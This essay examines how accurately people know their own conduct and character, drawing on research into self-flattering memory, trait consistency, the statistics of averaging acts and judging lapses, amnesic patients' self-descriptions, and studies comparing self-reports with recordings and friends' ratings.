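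Mejia-Rivas concedes one kind of case to Wilson. When a person's self-worth or self-image is at stake, he thinks she may learn more by looking at herself as an outsider would, or by asking someone wise and detached. Close relatives may be as biased as she is. Questions about how one has treated other people very often involve self-worth or self-image, so the concession covers much of what Seneca reviewed at night.

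### Remembering how generous one was

A person might get her motive right and still be wrong about what she did. Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 3,190 people (*Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, 2020). Each participant made five decisions about how to divide money, each time with a different anonymous stranger. In the two laboratory experiments, participants then spent about five minutes on arithmetic and other questions before a surprise memory test, in which they were paid for accurately recalling what percentage they had given away on average.

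On average, people remembered giving more than they had. In four of the experiments, the researchers also asked each participant what division would be fair. The error came mainly from people who had given less than they themselves considered fair, whether their standard was high or low. Those who had met or exceeded their own standard showed no such bias. The result for those who exceeded it counts against the idea that people with poor memories simply guessed that they had done what they thought was right, because such guesses would have made this group remember giving less than they had.

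In the last two experiments, the researchers made a second group enter the same divisions as the first and told them they were not responsible for the amounts. Some said they felt responsible anyway, and those whose enforced gifts fell below their own standard still remembered the gifts as larger than they were. People who felt no responsibility remembered without bias. This gives some support to Seneca's practice of pardoning himself before he reviews his day, although he pardons acts for which he holds himself responsible. The researchers did not randomly assign who felt responsible, so the people who did may have differed in other ways from those who did not.

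The bias was also far from universal. In the third experiment, where every percentage point of error reduced the payment, more than half of the 143 people who had fallen short of their own standard recalled their average exactly. Some of the others may have lied, although lying would have reduced their payment and the experimenter already knew the answer. Carlson and colleagues also asked for an average over five decisions, so someone who forgot the time she gave nothing would get the average wrong even if she remembered the other four perfectly. The experiments therefore test quick summaries of one's conduct at least as much as memory for a single act.

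A more dramatic claim about moral memory has held up less well. *Memories of unethical actions become obfuscated over time* (Kouchaki and Gino, 2016) reported, from nine studies with more than 2,100 participants, that people remembered their unethical actions less clearly and vividly than their other actions. Kouchaki and Gino called this "unethical amnesia" and suggested that it helps explain why people keep behaving dishonestly.

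Stanley, Yang and De Brigard (2018), in *No evidence for unethical amnesia for imagined actions*, objected that this confuses how vivid a memory feels with how accurate it is. A man may have only a hazy memory of leaving a small tip and still know exactly how small it was. They ran three studies, each with about 230 people, on memory for wrongs that participants had only imagined committing. Two tried to replicate directly the only original study that had measured accuracy, and the third used a new story. None found that people remembered unethical actions less accurately. FORRT's page on Kouchaki and Gino's paper, part of an online atlas of replications, records both the 2018 attempt and a 2024 attempt by Holzmeister and colleagues as failures.

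Unethical amnesia is therefore not an established effect, at least for the accuracy of memory. The failed replications do not refute Carlson and colleagues, who studied real decisions about money and found that people misremembered them in a flattering direction, not that they forgot them. But their result also needs independent replication, especially since they found no bias in most participants.

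People can also flatter themselves with accurate memories. Stanley, Henne and De Brigard (2019) point out that people who readily recall events that show their good side have not necessarily forgotten the others. Stanley and De Brigard (2019) argue that when people do remember their past wrongs, they compare the recent ones with the distant ones in a way that makes them seem to have improved. This complicates Kant's advice to compare one's present and past conduct to find out whether one has really reformed. A person could make that comparison sincerely and remember every act correctly, but choose the acts that show progress.

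### What a diary can keep

Suppose Ruth's brother phones on Tuesday morning to ask for a £500 loan, and she refuses. That evening she wants to write down what happened. She can recover some parts of the act better than others.

Ruth can usually remember what she did. She knows that she refused, and probably roughly what she said. If she writes down the amount and her words, she can check her memory against them in March, when she may recall offering him half. A diary would also have helped Carlson's participants, who could have worked out their averages from five written figures. But their errors appeared within minutes, so by bedtime Ruth may already be writing a version that is kinder to herself. Ignatius's penitent did better in this respect by marking each fault when it happened, although in company.

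Ruth can recover the circumstances only so far as she noticed them. She knows that she was late for work and that he had asked twice before, but not that he was calling from outside the bank or how he took her answer. She can learn those things only by asking him, not by writing for an hour. If she answered the same few questions every evening, such as who else the act affected, she would have less freedom to leave out whatever embarrasses her. Mejia-Rivas makes the related point that a person can keep her own biases out of an investigation by following a simple fixed procedure, even if she carries it out herself.

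Her feelings are harder to check. Ruth remembers being annoyed, and no one else is in a better position to say. Even Wilson, who argued that strangers could predict what influences a person's moods as well as that person could, relied on people's own reports of their moods. But remembering a feeling differs from noticing it at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Maja Spener proposes that these are separate ways of knowing one's experiences, with different strengths and weaknesses, and that researchers should assess their reliability case by case. A note made on Tuesday at least saves Ruth from reconstructing her annoyance after she and her brother have made up.

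Ruth should probably write down the feeling before she tries to explain it. In another of Wilson's experiments, students rated their satisfaction with their dating relationships. The ratings were less accurate at predicting whether a couple would still be together months later if the student had first listed reasons why the relationship was going as it was. The students were not explaining a past act, so the result applies only loosely to Ruth, but it suggests that looking for reasons can distort a person's report of what she feels.

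A diary protects Ruth's account of her motive least. She may write that she refused because her brother has to learn to manage his money, but she may have refused because she was saving for a holiday or because he had forgotten her birthday. Writing the first reason down on Tuesday will stop her from replacing it with a better one later, but it won't make it true. It may even do harm, because in a year she will find it in her own handwriting and believe it, as the people in the park believed their reversed answers. Writing more won't always help. Kant also warned against obsessive self-scrutiny, which Ware says appears in the diaries of Pascal and Haller.

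Ruth would do better to write the motive down as a guess, along with the other reasons she might have had. If she lends £500 in April to a friend who is no better with money than her brother, she will have grounds to cross out her original guess.

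## How many acts it takes to know a trait

Suppose Ruth's diary is right in every detail, including her guess that she refused her brother the £500 because he has to learn to manage his money. Then she knows what she did on Tuesday and why. But she could be a generous woman who was strict once, or a strict woman who is generous when her friends are watching. One refusal fits both descriptions, so she needs to know how many more acts she would have to examine to decide between them.

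### Honest in exams

The philosopher John Doris doubts that people are consistent enough for a description as broad as "generous". In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character* (2002), he calls a trait robust if we can confidently expect a person who has it to act on it in many kinds of situation, including some that make this difficult. He argues that Aristotle and his followers consider virtues robust traits, and that researchers who observe behaviour systematically seldom find the consistency such traits would produce.

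Doris accepts that a person often behaves the same way when much the same situation recurs. A girl may refuse to copy in exams term after term, but he doubts that this is a good guide to whether she would keep extra change given to her by mistake or lie to her parents. His oldest evidence is Hartshorne and May's large 1928 study of schoolchildren. They found that children behaved inconsistently even across quite similar situations, and concluded that honesty was "a function of the situation" and not an inner entity. Doris would therefore credit the girl with a "local" trait, honesty in exams, but not with honesty in general.

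He also relies on experiments that change one small thing about a situation. In one, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who had just found a dime in a phone booth were far more likely to help someone who dropped some papers. This shows that a trivial event can affect behavior a good deal. But the experimenters observed each person only once, so they could not show that the same person is helpful in one place and unhelpful in another. The study of schoolchildren is more relevant here because Hartshorne and May compared the same children's behavior in different situations.

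Some virtue ethicists reply that Doris has attacked a view they don't hold. Swanson, in *John Doris’ Excellence Adventure* (2018), argues that an Aristotelian virtue is a disposition to respond well to the reasons in each situation, so a virtuous person's outward behaviour can vary. This is a fair defence of some of the people who hurried past a groaning stranger in the experiment O'Hagan cites, since they were late for a talk they had agreed to give and nobody can answer every call for help. It is harder to see how the dime gave anyone a reason to act differently. The reply also makes Ruth's task harder, because she would have to judge whether each refusal was justified as well as count her refusals.

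Even if Doris is right, Ruth can still learn something useful. "I turn my brother down when he catches me on the way to work" would be a local trait, like the one O'Hagan's hurried woman discovers, that she forgets what she owes people when she feels slighted. Ruth would need several such phone calls to establish her trait, but she would not need to know how she acts in other situations, such as with waiters.

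### Averaging over occasions

Psychologists have had a similar argument since 1968, when Walter Mischel called broad traits "untenable". William Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) argues that both sides were right. In his studies, people carried an electronic organiser for a few weeks and rated their current behaviour several times a day, from 1 to 7, on five broad traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. The typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages differed from each other. Mischel had also found that behaviour in one situation correlated with behaviour in a different one at no more than about 0.3 to 0.4, so the most talkative guest at a party is unlikely to be the most talkative person in a seminar.

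Seymour Epstein proposed in 1979 that people might vary around different central points. Fleeson tested this by averaging each person's ratings over one week and comparing the result with the same person's average for another week. The correlation was typically about 0.9.

A formula that psychologists call Spearman-Brown explains how weak correlations between single acts can become strong correlations between averages. If single acts correlate at *r*, then the average of *k* acts correlates with the average of *k* other acts by the same people at

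*k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

Suppose *r* is 0.2. Then a fifth of the variation in single acts comes from lasting differences between people, and the rest comes from chance features of the occasion. Averaging ten acts leaves the lasting part at 0.2 but cuts the chance part from 0.8 to 0.08. The lasting part is now 0.2 out of 0.28, or 0.71, which matches the formula.

| Acts averaged | If single acts correlate at 0.2 | If single acts correlate at 0.4 |
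|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The two examples from Seneca's nightly review would therefore be a poor basis for comparing his temper with anyone else's, even if he remembered both perfectly. A month of nightly reviews would be much better. The first ten acts help most, and the next twenty raise the correlation by only 0.17.

More recent studies suggest that ten reports may often be enough. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* (2021) found that differences between people accounted for 31 to 55 per cent of the variation in older people's daily behaviour, depending on the trait. Using that share as *r* in the formula, ten reports would have a reliability of 0.82 to 0.92. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026) found shares of 48 to 58 per cent for momentary ratings of the same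 five traits.

These figures are compatible with Doris's view, because one ordinary week is much like another. Someone who sees the same colleagues and family every week may behave much the same on average each week because her circumstances repeat, which is how Doris explains much of the regularity we see in people. Thirty exams would give a precise estimate of the girl's honesty in exams but would not show what she does with excess change. To learn how honest she is in general, she would have to examine her acts across the different kinds of situation in which people can be honest or dishonest.

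Fleeson's result is good evidence that people's averages are stable but weaker evidence that they are accurate, because the participants rated their own behaviour. If a man flatters himself in every rating, his weekly averages could agree closely and all be too high. Doris complains that personality researchers have relied on self-reports because observing behaviour is expensive, and he cites a finding that self-reports and behaviour sometimes barely correlate.

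### What one lapse is worth

Averaging gives every act the same weight, but some acts are much better evidence than others. Suppose an honest person returns excess change 95 per cent of the time and a less honest person 70 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, but it seems realistic that even the less honest person usually gives the money back. Nina wants to know which she is, and has no idea to begin with.

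An honest person would return the money 95 times in 100 and a less honest one 70 times, so if she returns it, her act favours honesty by only 1.36 to 1 (95/70). An honest person would keep it 5 times in 100 and a less honest one 30 times, so if she keeps it, her act counts 6 to 1 against honesty. To combine several acts, she multiplies these ratios. Five returns favour honesty by 4.6 to 1 and six by 6.2 to 1, so she needs about six returns to offset one lapse. Ten returns in a row would favour honesty by 21 to 1, and keeping the money once would reduce that to 3.5 to 1.

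Nina should not conclude from one lapse that she is dishonest, because even an honest person will keep the money about one time in twenty. If she has nineteen returns and one lapse, the whole record favours honesty by about 55 to 1. Someone with the same record and a scrupulous conscience who considered only the lapse would get odds of 6 to 1 against her own honesty.

The ratios also depend on the circumstances. If the manager is watching, almost everyone returns the money, so returning it reveals almost nothing. Doris likewise counts good behaviour as evidence of a trait mainly in situations he calls diagnostic, which are unfavourable enough that many people behave otherwise. Six returns in front of the same manager would not offset a lapse, because the calculation requires each return to be separate evidence.

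A lapse can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that both kinds of people fail to notice the extra money one time in ten, and so keep it. An observer who sees only that Nina kept the money should then count it about 2.6 to 1 against her, instead of 6 to 1. Nina may know whether she noticed, which is an advantage of examining her own act, but she also has a motive to decide afterwards that she did not.

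### Counting faults

Liu Zongzhou had moral reasons for recording only faults, but the calculation also gives some support to the practice as a way to gain self-knowledge. If most people usually behave honestly, a dishonest act is more informative about a person's honesty than an honest one. A person who can record only a few of her acts would therefore learn more from recording her lapses.

Nina also needs to know how many times she received excess change. We would expect six lapses from a less honest person who received it twenty times, but also from an honest person who received it 120 times. Franklin's chart had the same weakness, since an evening without a spot against Temperance could mean that he had resisted a good dinner or that nobody had offered him one. If Nina records the number of occasions as well as the number of lapses, she can subtract to find how often she returned the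 change, so she doesn't need to record the returns separately.

For more demanding virtues, merits are more informative than faults. Suppose a brave person would go into a burning house to rescue a stranger 30 per cent of the time, and a less brave one 5 per cent. Going in is then six times as likely for the brave person, while staying outside is only 1.36 times as likely for the less brave one. Someone who recorded only the times she stayed outside would leave out her best evidence. Liu's rule therefore suits promises and borrowed money better than heroism. Doris similarly suggests that someone may count as a coward after faltering only occasionally, while we expect a loyal person to be loyal almost always.

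### More memories, more confidence

Nina can only average the acts she remembers, and people may choose flattering ones even when each memory is accurate. Suppose she is the less honest person, and out of a hundred occasions she returned the money on seventy and kept it on thirty. She remembers every return but only one lapse in three, so she recalls seventy returns and ten lapses and concludes that she returns the money 87.5 per cent of the time.

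If she thought back over a thousand occasions in the same way, she would still get 87.5 per cent. Averaging cancels errors that go in both directions, but hers always go in the same direction. More memories would also make her more confident of the wrong answer. Seven remembered returns and one lapse favour honesty by 1.4 to 1, while seventy returns and ten lapses favour it by about 32 to 1.

Nina would do better to choose which occasions to examine before she knows how she will act on them. Fleeson's participants had to rate whatever they were doing at the time, so they could not search their memories for a good example. Nina could decide to write down what she does the next twenty times a cashier makes a mistake in her favour, although knowing that she will write it down may make her more honest than usual.

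### Describing traits without remembering acts

Few people could list thirty occasions when they could have been generous, but most can say almost immediately whether they are generous. They might do this by quickly searching their memories for relevant acts, or by consulting a stored summary of what they are like.

The psychologist Stanley Klein (2013), in *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge*, describes a way to test whether people judge their own traits by recalling particular acts or by using stored summaries. If a person has to activate memories of generous acts to judge whether she is generous, then making the judgement should speed up her recall of such an act straight afterwards. In more than a dozen studies of healthy people, Klein and his colleagues consistently found no such effect, except where their theory predicted one. He concluded that people usually rely on the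 summaries.

People with amnesia provide a further test. *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom, 1996) describes W.J., a student who temporarily lost her memories of particular events after a head injury. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) reports that five days after the injury she could recall no events from the previous six months, including her first semester at university. Yet she rated what she had been like at university much as she did three weeks later, when her memory had returned. These ratings only weakly resembled her ratings of herself at high school, so she was not simply describing herself as she remembered being then.

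*A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self* (Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides, 2002) describes D.B., a man in his late seventies who had lost far more. His brain had gone without oxygen after a cardiac arrest. *Sameness and the self* (Klein, 2014) reports that he could not recall a single thing he had ever done or experienced. He did not know the year of his birth, and said the British had discovered America in 1812. But his ratings of his own traits were consistent across two sessions and agreed with his daughter's ratings of him. His ratings of his daughter did not agree reliably with her ratings of herself.

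These results show that people can describe their traits without recalling what they did, but Klein's comparison was a correlation, so it can't show that the descriptions are free of flattery. Some agreement is also to be expected, because most people describe most of their relatives as more kind than cruel. D.B.'s ratings of his daughter didn't match her ratings of herself, which suggests that this tendency doesn't fully explain the agreement about him. But her ratings of him are an opinion rather than a record of his conduct, and may be partly based on how he has always described himself.

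Aquinas could accept all this, since the summary may have come from acts that D.B. had forgotten. If the summary fairly reflects thousands of acts, chance would affect it far less than it would a deliberate review of ten. But a person who consults only the summary can't check whether it does.

Klein thinks people update such summaries during an experience, rather than by reviewing stored memories later. If so, an act affects the summary according to how the person understood it at the time. That may be why Franklin's idea of himself did not include pride until his friend went over particular instances with him.

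But people do not rely on summaries alone. Juskenaite and colleagues report that when someone consults a stored summary such as "I am an autonomous person", she tends to recall an occasion that does not fit it, such as asking a friend to show her how to use a video camera. This would help her see where the summary fails. If Ruth is generous to everyone but her brother, she also needs to know where her summary fails.

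### Whether self-descriptions keep up with change

A summary that was accurate ten years ago may be wrong now. K.C., another of the patients Klein discusses, had a motorcycle accident in 1981 that permanently destroyed his memory for events and changed his personality. *Memory as Social Glue* describes him as thrill-seeking and extroverted before the accident, and rather tranquil and reserved after it. More than ten years later, the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him to rate his own traits. His ratings matched his mother's view of him as he was now, not as he had been before the accident. He had apparently learned about his new character without being able to recall anything he had done since the accident.

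K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, did not update her view of her personality as it changed. Her self-ratings disagreed with how her daughter and a caregiver saw her, but matched her family's description of her before the illness. Klein says K.R. differed from K.C. in this way because he could still acquire general knowledge and she could not.

*Who Are You?*, a study of seven people with severe amnesia, suggests that K.C. may not have been typical. The patients' self-ratings stayed stable over a year but differed from their caregivers' ratings. The gap narrowed when the caregivers rated the patients as they were before the amnesia. This suggests that the patients were describing their former selves, and that a self-description can stay the same for a year and still be out of date. With seven patients, the study should probably count for more than K.C.'s single case.

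Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that some patients may not be consulting a summary. D.B. could have imagined a situation, noticed how he felt inclined to react, and judged his traits from that, much as Cassam's Woody imagined his children's untidy bedrooms. K.C. would then have described his new character correctly because his reactions had changed, without having to learn about it. By 2016 nobody had tested this idea directly in patients with amnesia. If it is right, a person's self-description could be up to date even if she remembers none of her acts. But it would still depend on her knowing what she would do if, for example, a cashier gave her an extra ten-pound note, and she might be wrong about that until it happened.

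## Whether concrete self-judgements are more accurate than general ones

Nina could judge her honesty by remembering what she did when given too much change, or she could rely on her general impression of herself. To compare the two methods, researchers could record what a group of people did over several weeks, ask them both to recall particular acts and to describe their own traits, and see which answers matched the recordings more closely. None of the studies described below did this. Some asked people about traits and others about acts, and they checked the answers against different kinds of evidence, so most of their evidence on which method is more accurate is indirect.

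The psychologist David Funder divides accurate judgement of personality into four stages, which help to locate the error when a self-judgement is wrong. *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, a section of a W. W. Norton psychology textbook, applies them to self-judgement. Suppose Tom believes that he is a considerate listener. He can test this only if he has conversations in which a less considerate man would interrupt (relevance). He must be able to perceive the evidence of what he does (availability). He can hear himself start before his colleague has finished, but he can't see her wince if she is standing behind him. He must notice the evidence (detection), which he may not do if he is absorbed in his own point. Finally, he must interpret it correctly (utilisation), as an interruption and not as enthusiasm.

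Tom can know that he interrupted his colleague on Monday just by noticing and interpreting what he did. To know whether he is a considerate listener, he also needs some idea of how often other people interrupt, because trait words usually compare one person with others. In an example from W. W. Norton, a traveller who shrugs off a rude airline clerk learns little about herself, but if she watches one passenger shrug and the next one shout, she learns a good deal about both of them. In 1982 Lenny Skutnik, a government clerk, dived into the icy Potomac to rescue a drowning woman after a plane crash. He was reluctant to take credit, saying he had simply acted when he saw someone in need. He knew what he had done but apparently not how unusual it was, even though dozens of people had stood on the bank and watched.

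### Vague words

Butler thought people deceive themselves most easily about faults with no clear boundary. David Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg tested a similar idea in their 1989 article "Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation". They asked students to compare themselves with their peers on traits that could describe many kinds of behaviour, such as being sophisticated, and on narrower ones, such as being punctual. The students flattered themselves more on the vague traits. When the experimenters gave them only a few criteria to judge by, they rated themselves less favourably.

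In Funder's terms, this is an error of utilisation. A student asked whether she is sophisticated can take "sophisticated" to mean knowing about wine, if she knows about wine, but she has less choice about what "punctual" means.

The experiments support Butler on bias, but they don't measure tracking. Dunning and his colleagues did not check when anyone arrived. They inferred from the group's ratings that students flattered themselves, since most students can't be well above the typical student. They couldn't tell which students were exaggerating. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) review research on this better-than-average effect and note that researchers can sometimes compare self-evaluations with behavioural data, test scores or expert appraisals. Test scores are easier to find for skills such as arithmetic than for traits such as honesty.

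Perhaps for that reason, the largest body of evidence on tracking is about abilities. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses. According to Iowa State University (2014), where Krizan worked, the data came from more than 330,000 people. The average correlation between people's estimates of their abilities and their measured performance was 0.29. It was 0.63 for language competence and 0.09 for nonverbal skills, such as telling from someone's face whether he is lying.

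Seven of the meta-analyses separated specific self-assessments from global ones. The specific ones correlated with performance at 0.28 on average and the global ones at 0.18. Both correlations are low, and Zell and Krizan did not test whether the difference between them was statistically significant. The difference may also arise because the specific self-assessments more closely matched what was measured. A basketball player's opinion of her free throws should predict her free throws better than her opinion of her athleticism does, even if she judges her athleticism just as accurately. To show that she knows her free throws better, researchers would have to compare her opinion of her athleticism with a good measure of athleticism.

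A later meta-analysis of self-assessed intelligence, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024), pooled 115 samples with 36,833 people and found an overall correlation of 0.30 between self-assessed and measured intelligence. People judged their numerical ability more accurately than their general intelligence. Their judgements of verbal and spatial ability were no more accurate than their general ones, and their judgements of a mixed group of other specific abilities were slightly less accurate. The paper's explanation is that people often find out whether their sums are right, for example when they split a restaurant bill. If this is right, a narrow question helps only when people have had available feedback on the ability it asks about.

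People get much less feedback about how they treat others than about their arithmetic, because such feedback is often rude to give. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, for example, Miss Bates would never have told Emma that her joke was cruel. Asking themselves a more specific question may therefore help people less in judging their kindness than in judging their arithmetic.

Some evidence also favours asking one broad question about a trait over breaking it into smaller ones. Osberg (1986) quotes an earlier reviewer's conclusion that people's direct ratings of themselves on simple trait scales are, on average, more valid than the corresponding questionnaires, which add up the answers to many separate items.

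### Forty minutes on video

Gosling, John and colleagues (1998), in *Do People Know How They Behave?*, compared people's reports of what they had just done with a video of them doing it. Ninety business students met for forty minutes in groups of six to divide bonus money among six imaginary employees. Each student had to argue for one employee and also help the group reach a fair decision. Immediately afterwards, the students reported how often they had done things such as interrupting someone or reminding the group of the time limit. Four observers later counted the same 34 kinds of act from the videos, minute by minute. Two of the videos were unusable.

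The students' reports correlated with the observers' counts at 0.24 on average. Some acts were hard even for the observers to count, and for the 12 acts that they counted most consistently the average was 0.40. It varied a great deal from one act to another:

| Act | Correlation between self-report and video |
|---|---|
| Told a joke to lighten a tense moment | 0.72 |
| Took charge of things | 0.57 |
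| Reminded the group of the time limit | 0.41 |
| Expressed agreement with someone | 0.31 |
| Interrupted someone | 0.07 |

The students' reports showed roughly which of them had told jokes, but gave almost no indication of which had interrupted. Gosling and colleagues classified each act by the broad trait it best illustrated. The average correlation was 0.61 for the four acts typical of extraversion and 0.16 for the five related to agreeableness. This matters to anyone who reviews her day as Seneca did, because he mostly reviewed how he had treated other people. He also had to remember the whole day at bedtime, whereas the students had to remember only the last forty minutes.

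The reports were also biased. For the average desirable act, 57 per cent of the students claimed to have done it more often than the observers counted, 24 per cent claimed less often and 19 per cent matched the count. Students who scored higher on a test of narcissism exaggerated somewhat more. Students also tended to overreport acts that were hard for observers to see. Some of those reports may have been right. One of the acts, for example, was appearing cooperative in order to get one's way, and only the student could be sure she had done that.

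The question was about the acts themselves, not what they revealed, so relevance was not the problem. Students busy arguing for their candidate may not have noticed that someone else was still talking, which would be a failure of detection. If so, watching the video should help. In another study that used the same meeting, Robins and John asked people to rate their own performance, some after watching themselves on video. Those who had watched agreed with observers no better than those who had relied on memory. This suggests a failure of utilisation, because people who had just seen what they did still judged it differently from observers. But they were rating how well they had done, and someone counting her interruptions on the video might be more accurate.

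Gosling and colleagues compared their results with research on traits. Across three studies of behaviour, including their own, self-reports correlated with a single observer's reports at 0.21 on average. In two earlier studies of traits, self-ratings correlated with a peer's ratings at 0.20. When John and Robins asked people how well they had performed overall in a group discussion, 60 per cent rated themselves more favourably than observers did, close to the 57 per cent who exaggerated a typical desirable act.

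These comparisons give little support to the idea that people judge their acts more accurately than their traits, but they don't refute it. The studies had different participants, and a peer's opinion of someone's character is a weaker check than a video. A single spontaneous act is also harder to predict or report than an average over many, so equal correlations don't necessarily mean equal insight. The comparisons do make it hard to believe that focusing on specific acts is enough to prevent self-flattery, since the students flattered themselves even when reporting such acts immediately after a meeting that the researchers had filmed.

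### What friends know

The bonus meeting was an unusual situation, and people might know themselves better in ordinary life. Vazire and Mehl tested this in *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008). They asked 80 students to rate how much they did various everyday things compared with the average person, and friends, parents and partners rated the students on the same list. Each student then wore a small recorder for four days. It switched on for 30 seconds every twelve and a half minutes, without the student knowing when. This produced about 300 usable recordings per student, or two and a half hours of sound, and research assistants noted what the student was doing in each. The final analysis covered 20 behaviours, including arguing, singing, laughing and watching television.

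The students' ratings of themselves and the combined ratings of people who knew them both correlated with the recordings at 0.26 on average. For a single friend's ratings, the correlation was 0.23. The researchers separately asked 61 people in Austin, Texas, how accurate they thought such judgements were. These respondents expected people to know themselves better than others knew them for every behaviour on a list of 25 except laughing.

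Students and the people close to them were often right about different things. The students had some idea of how much they argued (0.28), while their friends and families had none (−0.05). Friends and families had a better idea than the students of how often the students went to class (0.33, against 0.07). A person who wanted to know both would do well to combine her own view with someone else's.

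These findings cover only behaviour that a microphone can pick up. Vazire and Mehl acknowledge that they could not capture acts such as helping others or showing respect, which are closer to what interests moral philosophers. Arguments occurred in only about 0.2 per cent of the recordings, so the result for arguing depends on very few incidents. The study also provides little evidence about bias, because a rating of "more than average" can't be compared directly with a percentage of recordings. The students rated themselves as laughing more and arguing less than average, but people who knew them rated them about as favourably.

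In a 1996 study by Kolar, Funder and Colvin, acquaintances' descriptions of a person's general traits predicted her behaviour in a laboratory better than her own descriptions did. Vazire and Mehl put the average correlations at 0.44 for acquaintances and 0.28 for the people themselves. Gosling and colleagues list only 0.12 for self-ratings in the same study, perhaps because they averaged over a wider set of items. Beer and Vazire (2017) compared general trait ratings with two days of recordings from 87 people and found modest validity for both self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings.

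According to the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire found that people judged themselves more accurately than close friends did on traits that are hard to see, such as anxiety. Friends judged more accurately on very desirable or undesirable traits, such as intelligence. Friends' ratings were often more flattering than people's ratings of themselves, so less flattery doesn't explain their greater accuracy on these traits. They could overrate people on a trait and still be better at judging who has more of it.

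Friends also have the advantage for some morally important traits. *An other perspective on personality* (2010), a set of meta-analyses by Connelly and Ones, drew its hypotheses from Funder's model. As Luan et al. (2019) summarise the results, other people's ratings of someone's conscientiousness and agreeableness generally predicted outcomes better than her own, although this depended on the outcome. Aristotle valued friends partly because we can observe our neighbours better than ourselves, and these results suggest that he was right about at least some traits. They do not show that a person learns from her friends' better judgement, which would require her friends to tell her what they think and her to believe them.

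### An hour at a time

Some judgements apply a trait word to a short stretch of time, as in "I was considerate this morning". They are more specific than "I am considerate" but less concrete than "I interrupted her twice". *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?*, a 2019 paper by Jessie Sun and Simine Vazire, examines judgements of this kind. For a week, 248 participants wore a recorder like the one in the earlier study and reported four times a day how extraverted, agreeable, conscientious or neurotic they had been. Each report was about a particular hour, according to Live Science's *People Don't Know When They're Being Jerks*. Six assistants listened to each participant's recordings and made their own ratings. The researchers could compare 2,938 observations in all.

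This design tests whether a person can tell which hours of her week she was friendlier in, like the woman in the first example who could rank her days by patience. People had insight into when they were being more or less extraverted and conscientious. There was weaker evidence that they knew when they were more or less agreeable.

The Psychologist gives two possible explanations for the result on agreeableness. People may not know when they are being considerate, or the observers may have been wrong because they had only short audio clips and could not see a smile or a rolled eye. Sun and Vazire think it plausible that people have less insight into their own agreeableness, since it depends so much on outward behaviour. The observers mostly agreed with each other, which suggests that they were picking up real signs of agreeableness, although all six could have missed the same visual cues.

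If the first reading is right, availability is probably the main difficulty. A person can tell that she is talking a lot because she hears herself do it. Whether she is being considerate depends partly on how other people take what she does, and she may have no good evidence of that. Emma needed Mr. Knightley to supply it. The result may also depend on how soon after acting people are asked to judge themselves. In research that Jayawickreme describes, participants did a series of activities and, after each one, rated their behaviour on five broad traits, including agreeableness. Two observers also rated it. Participants and observers agreed substantially, and when a participant's ratings changed from one activity to the next, the observers' ratings tended to change with them.

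But Gosling's students also reported right away, and they had little idea how often they had interrupted. Perhaps people can tell that they were rather disagreeable during an activity without being able to count the disagreeable things they did. If so, rating the last hour would sometimes be a better way to learn about one's conduct than listing separate acts. No study described here compares the two directly.

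### Remembering or consulting a belief

In 2002 Michael Robinson and Gerald Clore studied how people answer questions about the emotions they felt over periods of different lengths. When the question covered the last few hours or days, people took longer to answer as the period grew, as one would expect if they were searching their memories. For much longer periods this pattern disappeared. Robinson and Clore concluded that people were then reporting what they believed about themselves in general instead of recalling particular episodes.

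Their experiments were about feelings rather than conduct, but Klein similarly found that people could describe their traits without recalling what they had done. If conduct works the same way, asking "How patient have you been this year?" may produce the same answer as "Are you patient?", because a year is too long to search for particular acts. Tom would be more likely to consult his memory if he asked himself how patient he was in this morning's meeting.

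Recalling particular acts would help a person judge himself only if his memory were less biased than his general belief about himself. Gosling and colleagues suggest that people might store a flattering version of each act, or might store their acts accurately and then select the good ones when they form an opinion of their character. They found that people's reports of their acts were already flattering within minutes of the acts. They conclude that self-descriptions may be biased just because people's perceptions of their acts are, although they don't rule out further bias when people generalise.

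A general belief about oneself can also influence how one reports a particular act. In the meta-analyses that Zell and Krizan combined, people judged their ability at a task scarcely more accurately after trying it (0.29) than before (0.27). They point to experiments in which people with a low opinion of their ability found a task harder than people with a high opinion did, even though both groups did equally well. Likewise, a man who thinks he is a good listener may leave a meeting believing that he listened well. His report of the meeting will then seem to support his opinion of himself, even though it is partly a result of that opinion.

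Comparing several occasions may correct this, because a pattern is harder to explain away than one incident. A textbook published by W. W. Norton cites a study of male veterans who had relapsed into drinking. Soon after the relapse, they tended to blame a stressful day or a fight with their wives. As time passed, they became more likely to see it as part of a chronic pattern. The textbook treats the later view as more perceptive, and it probably is. But the men may also have learned from their therapists that this was the right thing to say, and the change alone does not show which explanation was correct.

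### Daffodils

A forecast can be as concrete as a memory. "I will buy a daffodil at the charity sale next month" specifies an act, a place and a time. It uses no vague words, so nobody can make it true by choosing a convenient definition.

Nicholas Epley and David Dunning tested forecasts of this kind in their 2000 article "Feeling 'Holier Than Thou'". About five weeks before a charity sale of daffodils at their university, they asked students whether they would buy one. Eighty-three per cent said they would. The students expected 56 per cent of their peers to buy one, and 43 per cent of those asked did. In another experiment, students predicted that they would give $2.44 of a five-dollar payment to charity and that other people would give $1.83. Students who actually received the money gave $1.53.

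The students still flattered themselves when they predicted a concrete act. Their predictions about other people were much more accurate, so they seem to have had a reasonable idea of what people do but not applied it to themselves. In Funder's terms, the failure begins at relevance, because the act has not happened yet and there is nothing to detect. Students have to rely on something else, and Epley and Dunning argue that people rely too much on their view of their own character and too little on what people generally do in that situation. A man who reasons that he will buy a daffodil because he is generous is basing a specific prediction on a general judgement about his character.

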